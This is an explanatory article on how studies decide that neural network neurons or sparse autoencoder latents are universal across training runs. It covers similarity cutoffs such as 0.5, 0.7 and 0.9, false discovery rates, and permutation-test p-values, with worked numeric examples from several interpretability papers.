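# Choosing cutoffs and controlling false discoveries when thousands of neural network features are declared universal

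## What does it mean to declare a feature universal, and why does testing thousands cause errors?

Universality is the idea that neural networks trained separately come to contain the same working parts. For example, two language models that start from different random numbers might each develop a component that responds to French text. The idea matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if universality is largely true, a detailed analysis of one model should carry over to others. If the parts differ completely from model to model, it makes less sense to put a lot of manual work into the details of any one of them.

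To decide whether a feature is universal, a researcher measures how similar it is to every feature of another network and checks whether the highest similarity passes a cutoff. When the researcher repeats this for tens of thousands of features, each with tens of thousands of possible partners, an error that is rare for any one feature happens hundreds of times.

### Units, similarities and best matches

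A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. One neuron in the GPT2 family of language models activates almost only when the previous token contains a comma. Many other neurons activate in several unrelated contexts, so they are harder to describe.

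Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the long list is a latent. A latent's encoder vector determines when it fires, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that fires on percent signs attached to numbers. Some universality studies compare neurons and others compare latents, and the word "unit" covers both.

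Similarity between two units usually means one of two quantities. The first, the Pearson correlation, compares their activations. Suppose a unit in network A has activations 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 on five tokens, and a unit in network B has 0, 1, 6, 0, 3 on the same five. Subtracting each unit's mean (1 and 2), multiplying the differences token by token and adding the products gives 14. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(8 × 26) ≈ 14.4, gives a correlation of 0.97. This is close to the maximum of 1 because the two units rise and fall on mostly the same tokens. The correlation is not affected by B's activations being larger overall.

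Cosine similarity compares decoder vectors, so it needs no text. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) it is 8/9, or about 0.89, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) it is 0. The definition in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires both vectors to lie in the same space, so this measure suits two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model from different random seeds (the starting numbers). The two "networks" being compared are then the two autoencoders.

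Paulo and Belrose give example pairs of latents at different similarities. At 0.97, both latents fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often". At 0.75, both fire on percent signs. At 0.44, one fires on abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks. Because they chose low-similarity examples in which only one latent had a good explanation, the pairs do not show how often latents with a given similarity share a meaning.

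A unit's best match is the most similar of the K candidate units in the other network. The study declares a match if their similarity passes the cutoff, and the universal fraction is the share of units with a declared match. For example, if five units have best-match similarities of 0.95, 0.81, 0.72, 0.44 and 0.20, the universal fraction is 60% with a cutoff of 0.7 and 40% with a cutoff of 0.8. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses the same quantity and calls it the "one-way match rate".

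This matching is one-way because several units in A can have the same best match in B. Some researchers prefer a one-to-one pairing, computed with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. For autoencoder latents the choice seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents hardly changed, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of latents matched under the two rules overlapped by 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. Using one-to-one pairing and requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 on both encoder and decoder vectors, Paulo and Belrose reported a universal fraction of 42% for two autoencoders on the small model Pythia 160M and 30% for larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B.

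### Why the best of many candidates looks good by chance

GPT2-medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons in total. Comparing two copies trained from different seeds means computing 98,304 × 98,304 correlations, about 9.7 billion. The study then keeps only the largest of each neuron's 98,304 correlations. The largest of so many correlations is high even when the neurons are unrelated. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, compare the effect to finding two people who look alike but are not related. This happens easily in a big city because there are so many people to compare, even though any two strangers are unlikely to look alike.

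If each of K unrelated candidates independently has probability p of passing the cutoff by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a latent fires on exactly one token in a text of a million tokens, and every candidate also fires on exactly one token, picked at random. The probability p that a given candidate fires on the same token is one in a million, and when it does, the correlation is exactly 1. With 98,304 candidates, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 9.4%, so among 98,304 such latents, roughly 9,200 would have a perfect best match by chance. Real latents fire much more often. Gerasimov and colleagues measured average rates of 0.44% of tokens for latents that reappear in nearly all of their autoencoders and 0.18% for those that reappear in almost none. But the rarer a latent is, the fewer coincidences it takes to produce a high correlation.

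The same thing happens with units that are active all the time. Fan, Han and Liu drew 60 observations of several hundred unrelated variables and found the largest absolute correlation between one variable and the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, then did the same with several thousand variables. With 60 observations, the correlation between two unrelated variables is typically around 0.13 in size. The correlation size that an average of one unrelated candidate will exceed works out to about 0.41 with 800 candidates and 0.47 with 6,400. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out that the largest correlation can get close to 1 if the number of observations stays fixed while the number of candidates keeps growing.

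Chance correlations shrink as the number of tokens grows. On 100 million independent tokens, the best of 98,304 unrelated neurons would have a correlation below 0.001, too low to be mistaken for a match. For decoder vectors, chance similarity shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Among 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT2-small, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

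Large studies can also declare features universal by mistake. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so 100 million tokens amount to far fewer independent observations. Units in language models also share broad activation patterns. For example, some activate according to position in the passage, and some on any text that is not English. Two such units correlate for a real reason without having the same specific function, and a search over 98,304 candidates will pick out whichever overlaps most. A larger sample does not remove this overlap, because it isn't sampling noise.

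A best match should be compared with the best match found among the same number of unrelated candidates. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, illustrate this with data on gene activity in 90 people. They selected 25 measurements out of 47,292 to predict the activity of one gene, and their prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual activity. If the best 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements would ordinarily produce a correlation about that high, the finding is not impressive.

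### False matches and missed matches

Statisticians formalise this comparison with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real match. The p-value of a best match is the probability, under that assumption, of getting a best match at least as strong as the observed one. A small p-value means that a best match this strong would rarely occur if the null hypothesis were true.

A study can make two kinds of error when it declares matches. A false match is a unit the study declares matched that has no real counterpart. A missed match is a unit that has a real counterpart but whose similarity falls below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

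Researchers in many fields accept a 5% chance of a false positive on a single test. At that rate, testing 98,304 neurons that have no counterparts would produce about 4,915 false matches on average. In 2009, researchers demonstrated this problem in neuroscience by scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, of a kind then in common use, tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same error for a language model. When a BERT network with random weights was given 300 movie reviews, some of its internal components correlated with whether a review was positive or negative at p < 0.05. The paper treats this as the easy case because standard corrections for multiple testing would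 remove such weak correlations.

One of the two common targets for a correction is the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one declared match is false. For m independent tests that each have a chance α of a false match, it is 1 − (1 − α)^m. With 98,304 neurons and α at one in 100,000, the family-wise error rate is 63%. Lowering it to 5% requires an α of about one in two million, and a rule that strict will miss many real matches.

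*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced an alternative, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among those declared. The share counts as zero if the study declares nothing. Controlling this rate allows some errors as long as they are a small part of the list on average. When no unit has a real counterpart, every declared match is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of declaring at least one match, which is also the family-wise error rate. When some matches are real, the false discovery rate is smaller.

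Suppose a study declares 1,253 of 98,304 neurons universal, or 1.27%. Gurnee and colleagues found this many above their cutoff in GPT2-medium, though they averaged each neuron's score over four other networks, which this example ignores. How many of the 1,253 are false depends on the chance that a neuron without a counterpart passes anyway, which can't be determined from the count alone.

| Chance of a false match, per neuron | Expected false matches | Remaining matches | False share of the list |
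|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,243 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,155 | 8% |
| 1% | 983 | 270 | 78% |

Only neurons without a real counterpart can add false matches, so the second column is an upper bound. At a chance of about 1.27% per neuron, luck alone would account for all 1,253 matches. Nobody can tell from the count alone which row applies.

Each neuron is compared with 98,304 candidates, so its best match can pass the cutoff by luck even when a single unrelated pair almost never does. If the candidates were independent, a 0.1% chance of a lucky best match per neuron would mean that a single unrelated pair passes about once in 98 million tries. For a 1% chance, it would be about once in 10 million.

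The 1% row also shows why a p-value is not the probability that a match is false. With a cutoff of p = 0.01, every neuron on the list has a p-value of 0.01 or less, yet nearly four in five are there by luck. The p-value describes how often unmatched neurons pass, but the share of false matches on the list also depends on how many matched neurons there were to find.

### Listing matched units or estimating how many there are

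Universality studies have two aims, and Gurnee and colleagues pursue both in their paper. One is discovery. If universal neurons are more likely to be understandable, researchers can use a list of them to decide where to look. The other is to find out how much of a network is universal.

A list needs to be trustworthy entry by entry. Someone who is going to spend a week studying a neuron wants to know that it probably is what the list claims, and does not much mind if the list left others out. The false discovery rate describes exactly this. An estimate of the matched share has to get the total right, and for that the missed matches count as much as the false ones. The expected share of units that a study declares is

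declared share = π × d + (1 − π) × α

where π is the share of units with a real counterpart, d is the chance that such a unit passes the cutoff, and α is the chance that a unit without one passes.

Suppose 10,000 of the 98,304 neurons have real counterparts (π = 10.2%), the cutoff is so strict that only a tenth of them pass, and α is 0.1%. The study declares about 1,000 real matches and 88 false ones. Only 8% of the list is wrong, but its length badly underestimates the universal fraction, at 1.1% instead of 10.2%. If a looser cutoff passes 8,000 of the real ones along with 2,000 false ones, the study declares 10,000 matches. That total is exactly right, but one in five of the declared matches is false.

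The two aims are easy to confuse. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for latents that carry information about whether a movie review is positive. This is a different question from universality, but it raises the same statistical problem. He tested 512 latents with a method that holds the false discovery rate at 10%, and it selected 129 of them, or 25%. Over many repetitions, lists made this way contain at most 10% false entries on average, which is about 13 for a list of this length. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry relevant signal and that 75% do not. The 75% claim does not follow, because the other 383 latents only failed to pass a strict test, and some may well carry signal too weak for 4,096 reviews to reveal.

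Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimated how often latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and took one as the reference. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a latent with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dividing this count by 95 gives an estimated probability that the latent reappears. The average over all latents was about 0.75, which is also the universal fraction averaged over the 95 comparisons. Repeating the comparison gives a precise estimate of how often latents pass the cutoff, but it does not provide α or d. If the 0.7 cutoff is too lenient or too strict, averaging over 95 comparisons does not remove the resulting bias.

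## Where do cutoffs such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 come from, and how much do the results depend on them?

Gerasimov and colleagues took their cutoff of 0.7 from an earlier paper, and most researchers get theirs the same way. Relying on convention makes studies easier to compare, but it assumes that a similarity of 0.7 means the same thing in a different model, in a larger autoencoder or with another similarity measure.

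Another option is to plot the best-match similarities of all units and, if they form a high cluster and a low cluster, put the cutoff between them. This assumes that the high cluster contains the real matches and the low cluster the false ones. The method fails when the similarities form one broad hump, or when real but imperfect matches end up in the low cluster.

A researcher can also measure a baseline and set the cutoff some margin above it. The baseline is the similarity a unit reaches with candidates that cannot be its specific counterpart. This approach assumes that the baseline captures everything the researcher wants to discount. Researchers must still choose the margin, and they often pick a round number.

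### The 0.5 cutoff for neurons

The 0.5 cutoff comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who set it as a margin over a baseline. They compared five copies of GPT2-small that differed only in their random seed, and did the same with five copies of GPT2-medium. Because the copies shared an architecture and training data, the result is a rough upper limit on universality between networks that differ in more ways. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each neuron in copy a, they found the best match in each of the copies b to e.

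The baseline replaces a layer's neurons with random mixtures of all of them, computed by multiplying the layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers. Together the mixtures carry about the same information as the layer, but no mixture corresponds to a single neuron. If a neuron matches one of the other network's mixtures as well as it matches any of that network's real neurons, the other network has the information in that layer but no neuron dedicated to it.

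The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other copies:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a neuron in each of four other copies, averaged over the copies, minus the same average for mixtures. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with neurons in the four copies are 0.80, 0.76, 0.83 and 0.77, and its best correlations with mixtures are 0.22, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.21. The averages are 0.79 and 0.22, so the excess correlation is 0.57 and the neuron counts as universal at a cutoff of 0.5.

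In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the cutoff. That is 1.27%, although the paper reports 1.23%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. In Pythia-160M, a model from another family, 1.26% passed. In GPT2-small, 4.16% passed, which Gurnee and colleagues found surprising. That is about 1,530 of its 36,864 neurons, more than in GPT2-medium, which has 2.7 times as many neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues write that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. The baseline removes the part of a correlation that any mixture of neurons could produce, but it doesn't justify a margin of 0.5 rather than 0.4 or 0.6. In their abstract, they report that 1–5% of neurons are universal without stating the cutoff, which makes the figure look like a property of the models alone.

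Neurons above the cutoff also tend to have large weights, and they activate rarely but sometimes very strongly. For most other neurons, the weighted sum that determines the activation roughly follows a bell curve. This suggests that neurons with a high excess correlation are a distinct kind, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.5 in particular, because neurons above 0.4 or 0.6 probably differ from the rest in the same ways.

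Subtracting the baseline also means that a neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can never pass, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. At lower baselines, the subtraction can reverse the ranking of two neurons. A neuron with a best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.30 fails, while one with a best match of 0.58 and a baseline of 0.05 passes.

### The 0.7 cutoff for latents

The usual cutoff for latents is 0.7, and two groups arrived at it for different reasons. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large autoencoder contains latents that a small one lacks, or only finer versions of the same latents. They inserted latents from the large autoencoder into the small one and measured the effect on the reconstruction error. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified the latents by decoder cosine similarity.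 If a latent's best match in the small autoencoder was above the cutoff, they treated it as a version of something the small autoencoder already had, and otherwise as new.

To set the cutoff, they compared each latent's similarity with its effect on the reconstruction error when inserted alone. They chose 0.7 for autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and 0.4 for GemmaScope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, "based on our exploratory analysis". The cutoff was therefore specific to a model family, and it was chosen for comparing autoencoders of different sizes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) goes further and fits its cutoffs to the effects of removing latents.

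Paulo and Belrose took their 0.7 cutoff from a gap between two peaks in the distribution of similarities. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between two autoencoders, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. In the high peak, the two runs mostly gave a latent the same partner, and where the runs disagreed, the similarity was usually low. According to an earlier blog post on the work by their research group, EleutherAI, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both runs and 0.33 for the others. The post justifies the cutoff on the grounds that 0.7 excludes more than 99% of the latents whose two partners differ.

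This approach takes disagreement between the two runs as the sign of a false match, and fewer than one in a hundred such latents pass the 0.7 cutoff. It doesn't limit missed matches in the same way. Latents with the same partner in both runs averaged only 0.72, even though those that passed could score as high as 1, so many others probably fell below the cutoff. Requiring only that the two runs agree counts more latents as shared, but more than 30% were still unshared in the post's largest autoencoder, which had 131,000 latents.

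Agreement between the runs is also weaker evidence than a comparison with chance suggests. Two unrelated pairings of 32,768 latents would agree on only about one latent by luck. But researchers often start training with each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, and if the vectors stay similar during training, the second run partly repeats the first.

The universal fraction of 42% for Pythia 160M counts only latents that have the same partner in both runs and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The blog post had reported 53% for the same model, layer, number of latents and amount of training text, using the same cutoff and a nearly identical rule. The main text of the paper does not explain the drop.

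Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders, for a total of nine. About 58% of the latents in one autoencoder had no match when compared with a single other autoencoder, and about 35% had no match in any of the other eight. The decline fits a curve that levels off above zero, which would mean some latents remain unique to one training run however many runs a researcher adds. This conclusion also depends on the cutoff, because a latent that reaches a similarity of 0.65 in all eight other autoencoders counts as unique.

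All of these cutoffs are far above the similarity that chance accounts for, which is only about 0.14 in 768 dimensions. The choice among them is a judgement about how similar two latents must be to count as the same feature. A cutoff of 0.7 is lenient enough to match a latent that blends two features with each of those features. Suppose one autoencoder has separate latents for French text and legal text, with decoder vectors at right angles, and another has a single latent that adds both in equal amounts. The blended latent has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of the separate ones, so it matches both at a cutoff of 0.7 and neither at 0.8. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger autoencoders that were very similar to several latents in a smaller one, and they took this as a sign of blending.

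### One number, several rules

Studies from 2026 have kept the 0.7 cutoff but changed what it applies to. Gerasimov and colleagues, who cite Leask and colleagues for the cutoff, apply it only to decoder vectors. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows Gerasimov and colleagues but uses stricter labels. It labels a latent stable if it has a match in each of the other autoencoders (two in the main experiments) and unstable if it has a match in none, and it leaves the rest unlabelled.

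Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Paulo and Belrose for their measure but drop the encoder requirement and the one-to-one pairing. Delisle and Tan found that 47% to 66% of the latents that fire often enough to count as active were universal, depending on which of ten language models they looked at. They tested one-to-one pairing only on the 50 latents that matter most to GPT-2's predictions, and it made almost no difference there.

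The encoder requirement can greatly reduce the number of latents that count as matched. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that 48.28% of latents had a best-match decoder similarity above 0.7 in autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Only 1.74% also met Paulo and Belrose's requirement that the encoder and decoder vectors lead to the same partner and that both similarities exceed 0.7. The paper ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts decoder vectors pointing in opposite directions as similar, which is more lenient than the other studies.

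The choice of rule also changed the comparison of training methods. With a cutoff of 0.7 for both rules, adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights lowered the fraction of features counted as universal from 48.28% to 42.88% under the decoder-only rule but raised it from 1.74% to 12.54% under the strict rule.

Changing the similarity measure affects the results as much as changing the cutoff. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compared ten pairs of autoencoders trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. About 1% of latents had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other autoencoder, but 29% to 31%, depending on the text, had an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Two latents can fire on mostly the same tokens even when their decoder vectors point in quite different directions.

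| Study | Trained on | What has to reach 0.7 | Universal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan | Ten language models | Decoder similarity | 47–66% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Encoder and decoder similarity, same partner | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | MNIST images | Decoder similarity, ignoring sign | 48% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | MNIST images | Encoder and decoder similarity, same partner | 1.7% |
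| *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* | TinyStories-1M | Activation correlation | 29–31% |
| *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* | TinyStories-1M | Decoder similarity | 1.1% |

Differences in the rule do not explain all the variation in results. Jedryszek and Crook trained autoencoders on layer 3 of the model Pythia-70M and counted decoder similarities above 0.7, as did Delisle and Tan. Jedryszek and Crook found a fraction below 10% without the weight penalty, while Delisle and Tan found 47%. One likely reason is size, since Jedryszek and Crook's autoencoders had 16,384 latents, eight times as many as Delisle and Tan's. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that the share of latents with a match under another seed fell from 91.8% in autoencoders with 512 latents to 54.5% in those with 32,768, even though the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 17,856.

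### The 0.9 cutoff and planted features

The origin of 0.9 is less clear. Researchers sometimes use it in tests with synthetic features. They draw random directions, create each artificial activation by adding a few of them together, train an autoencoder on these activations and check how many of the directions it recovers. A strict cutoff makes sense here because the true directions are known, and a perfect autoencoder would reach a cosine similarity of 1 with each of them.

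Recent tests do not all use a cutoff of 0.9, and some use no cutoff. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work that counts a planted direction as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In one test it describes, two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, although only three planted directions had a latent above that cutoff. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) defines a recovery rate as the share of planted features for which some latent passes a cutoff, and treats the cutoff as a separate choice.

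*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids choosing a cutoff by pairing latents one to one with planted directions and reporting the average similarity of the pairs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plants 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and measures each one's similarity to its nearest latent. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.34. A similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore not evidence that a latent has recovered a feature in this setting, though it would be far above chance in 768 dimensions.

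A recovery rate also depends on how many latents the autoencoder has. The survey describes a benchmark with 16,384 planted directions and autoencoders of 4,096 latents. With one-to-one pairing, such an autoencoder can recover at most 25% of the directions at any cutoff.

A cutoff for recovery does not carry over directly to comparisons between seeds, because a planted test compares a learned latent with an exact vector, while a comparison between seeds involves errors in both latents. Suppose two autoencoders each learn a latent with cosine similarity c to the same true direction, and their errors are at right angles to each other. The errors then contribute nothing to the product of the two latents, so the latents' similarity to each other is c². Two latents that each reach 0.9 with the true direction have a similarity of 0.81. Two that each reach 0.8 have a similarity of 0.64, so they would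 fail a 0.7 cutoff between seeds even though each would pass it against the true direction. For c² to reach 0.7, each latent needs a similarity of about 0.84 with the true direction. If both autoencoders make the same errors, the similarity between seeds is higher than c².

### How far the fraction moves

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the 0.5 cutoff matters by reporting the fraction of neurons that counted as universal at three cutoffs. It applied the excess correlation of Gurnee and colleagues to five copies of GPT2-small, using 5 million tokens, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training.

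| Cutoff | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps | Growth from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% | 18.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% | 20.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% | 20.5% |

At 300,000 training steps, the fraction of neurons counted as universal is nearly five times as high with a cutoff of 0.4 as with 0.6. The fraction grows by about a fifth over training at every cutoff, which supports Nandan and colleagues' conclusion that the trend is robust. But the table doesn't support any particular level, since a different cutoff could have changed "about 5% of neurons are universal" to 11% or 2%.

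The table also shows that 5.62% of all neurons fall between 0.4 and 0.5, almost as many as the 5.71% above 0.5. If the fraction of neurons above the cutoff falls smoothly between the three cutoffs, moving the cutoff by 0.02 to 0.03 changes that fraction as much as 200,000 training steps do. Gurnee and colleagues found that for neurons with excess correlation above 0.5, the best correlation differed by about 0.105 on average between the best-matching and worst-matching of the four copies. A neuron near 0.5 can therefore pass when compared with one copy and fail when compared with another.

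The cutoff also affects other results that use the list of universal neurons. Nandan and colleagues report that more than 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later checkpoints. Some of the rest may have changed very little but fallen below the 0.5 cutoff. Their finding that zeroing all universal neurons disturbs the model's predictions more than zeroing all the others is more reliable, because it held at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

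Even at the same cutoff, details of the calculation can shift the fraction. Gurnee and colleagues found 4.16% in GPT2-small, while Nandan and colleagues found 5.71% at 300,000 steps. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four copies before applying the cutoff, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of copies and averaged the resulting fractions. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.475, so it fails under the first method but passes in one comparison out of four under the second. The amount of text and the stage of training also differed, so the averaging is only one possible reason for the gap.

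In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report the fractions of latents above 0.7 and 0.9. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on 18 small networks that solve physics equations, using three seeds for each network, and paired the decoder vectors one to one. On average, 1.5% of latents (about eight per autoencoder) were above 0.7 and 0.2% (about one) were above 0.9. The methods section also lists a fraction at 0.8, but the results table omits it.

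### When two peaks make the cutoff harmless

If the similarities form two separate clusters, the exact cutoff hardly matters. For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 latents have a similarity above 0.85, 5,800 are below 0.45 and only 200 are in between, every cutoff from 0.45 to 0.85 gives a universal fraction between 40% and 42%. Paulo and Belrose rely on this kind of argument when they say that the two peaks in their distribution allow them to analyse the fraction of shared latents. Their distribution does have two peaks, but the region between them can still contain many latents, so the choice of cutoff can still matter.

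Some similarities in the low peak are a product of the method, because one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, including those left over after the good pairs have formed. Others may belong to latents that have a real but imperfect counterpart, for example because one autoencoder has split a feature that the other keeps whole. A cutoff between the peaks counts both kinds of latent as unmatched.

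In Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST results without a weight penalty, 48.28% of latents had a best-match similarity above 0.7, and the average over all latents was 0.478. The latents above 0.7 contribute at least 0.338 to that average, so the rest can average at most about 0.27. With such a large gap between the two groups, moving the cutoff a little would probably not change the fraction much. But the encoder requirement reduced the same fraction to 1.74%, so a fraction that is stable under small changes in the cutoff can still depend heavily on the matching rule.

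In other cases there is no gap in the scores. In Nandan and colleagues' data, the number of neurons falls steadily between 0.4 and 0.6, and many neurons lie close to the cutoff on either side. For TinyStories-1M, the average best-match decoder similarity was 0.435, and only 1.1% of latents reached the 0.7 cutoff. Patil and colleagues' latents had a median similarity of 0.33, only slightly better than chance, since the nearest of 512 random directions in their 128-dimensional space would typically reach about 0.26. Only 1.5% of their latents were above 0.7, so any peak at high similarity must be very small.

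Whether two peaks appear can depend on how the autoencoder is trained, so finding them in one type of autoencoder doesn't mean they will appear in another. Jedryszek and Crook filtered out collapsed latents using a cutoff of 0.1 on a related quantity, the similarity between each latent's own encoder and decoder vectors. They justified the cutoff by the two peaks in the distribution of this similarity. With the weight penalty, TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest latents for each token, did show two peaks. BatchTopK autoencoders, which apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, showed only a general shift towards lower values.

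### What the full curve adds

A study can report the fraction of units counted as universal at every cutoff from 0 to 1, instead of at just one. The curve of these fractions starts at or near 100% and falls as the cutoff rises. Small changes in the cutoff matter little where the curve is flat, because few units have similarities in that range, and matter a lot where it is steep. A reader can also look up the fraction at the cutoff another study used.

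The average best-match similarity is not a substitute for the full curve, because curves with very different shapes can have the same average. If no similarity is negative, the average equals the area under the curve. In Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST results, one setting had an average of 0.506 and a universal fraction of 7.38% at a cutoff of 0.7. The setting without a weight penalty had a lower average, 0.478, but a universal fraction of 48.28% at the same cutoff. The first curve must therefore be above the second somewhere below 0.7, so which setting looks more universal depends on the cutoff. Neither the average nor the fraction at 0.7 is enough to show this alone.

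Plotting the fraction of universal neurons against the cutoff would also help explain a difference that Gurnee and colleagues left open, between 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.27% in GPT2-medium. In Nandan and colleagues' data, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 divides the fraction by 2.4. A threefold difference between two models could therefore come from a general shift in excess correlation of little more than 0.1 across all neurons. It could also come from an extra group of very well-matched neurons in GPT2-small. The fractions at 0.5 alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the full curves could. The difference between them would stay near three percentage points up to high cutoffs if GPT2-small had an extra group, and would shrink steadily as the cutoff rises if there were a general shift.

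## How is a p-value computed for a single feature's best match?

A permutation test measures how strong one unit's best match would be by chance. The researcher scrambles the data to remove any real correspondence between the two networks, searches again for the unit's best match, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of datasets, including the real one, in which the unit's best match is at least as strong as it is in the real data.

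### The procedure

1. Fix a unit i in one network. Record its activations on N inputs, and record the activations of its K candidates in the other network on the same inputs.
2. Compute the correlation of unit i with each candidate and keep the highest. Call it T.
3. Put the candidates' inputs in a random new order, the same order for all K candidates, and leave unit i alone. Its activation on input 1 may now sit beside the candidates' activations on input 57.
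4. Recompute all K correlations and keep the highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B shuffled best matches.
6. Set p = (1 + the number of shuffled best matches that are at least T) / (B + 1).

Step 2 defines a unit's best match as the highest value in its row of the correlation matrix. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of independently trained networks, used the same definition.

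Suppose a unit has activations 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 on five tokens, and there are two candidate matches, X with 0, 1, 6, 0, 3 and Y with 5, 0, 0, 4, 1. The unit's correlation is 0.97 with X and −0.60 with Y, so X is the best match. We can try all 20 ways of placing the unit's 3 and 2 on the five tokens, and p is the fraction whose best correlation is at least 0.97. If X were the only candidate, only the real arrangement would qualify, and p would be 1/20, or 0.05. With Y included, placing the 3 on the first token and the 2 on the fourth also qualifies, since it gives a correlation of 0.98 with Y. That makes p 2/20, or 0.10. Y is unrelated to the unit, but including it doubled the p-value because it added another way to get a high best match by chance.

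The test needs activations because it shuffles inputs, and decoder vectors have no inputs to shuffle. Shuffling the entries of a vector instead would assume that all dimensions of the space are interchangeable. A study that compares decoder vectors by cosine similarity therefore needs a different null distribution, such as one built from random directions.

### Why the formula adds 1

There are too many ways to order 100 million tokens to try them all, so the researcher draws B random shuffles. The obvious estimate of the p-value is b/B, where b is the number of shuffles whose best match scores at least as high as the real one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this estimate usually makes a test too lenient, and that (b + 1)/(B + 1) corrects it.

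If the unit has no counterpart, the real order of the inputs is one more random order. The real best match is then equally likely to take any place when ranked with the B shuffled ones, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). When it does, no shuffled match reaches it, so b is 0 and b/B gives a p-value of exactly zero, which passes every cutoff, even after correction for multiple tests.

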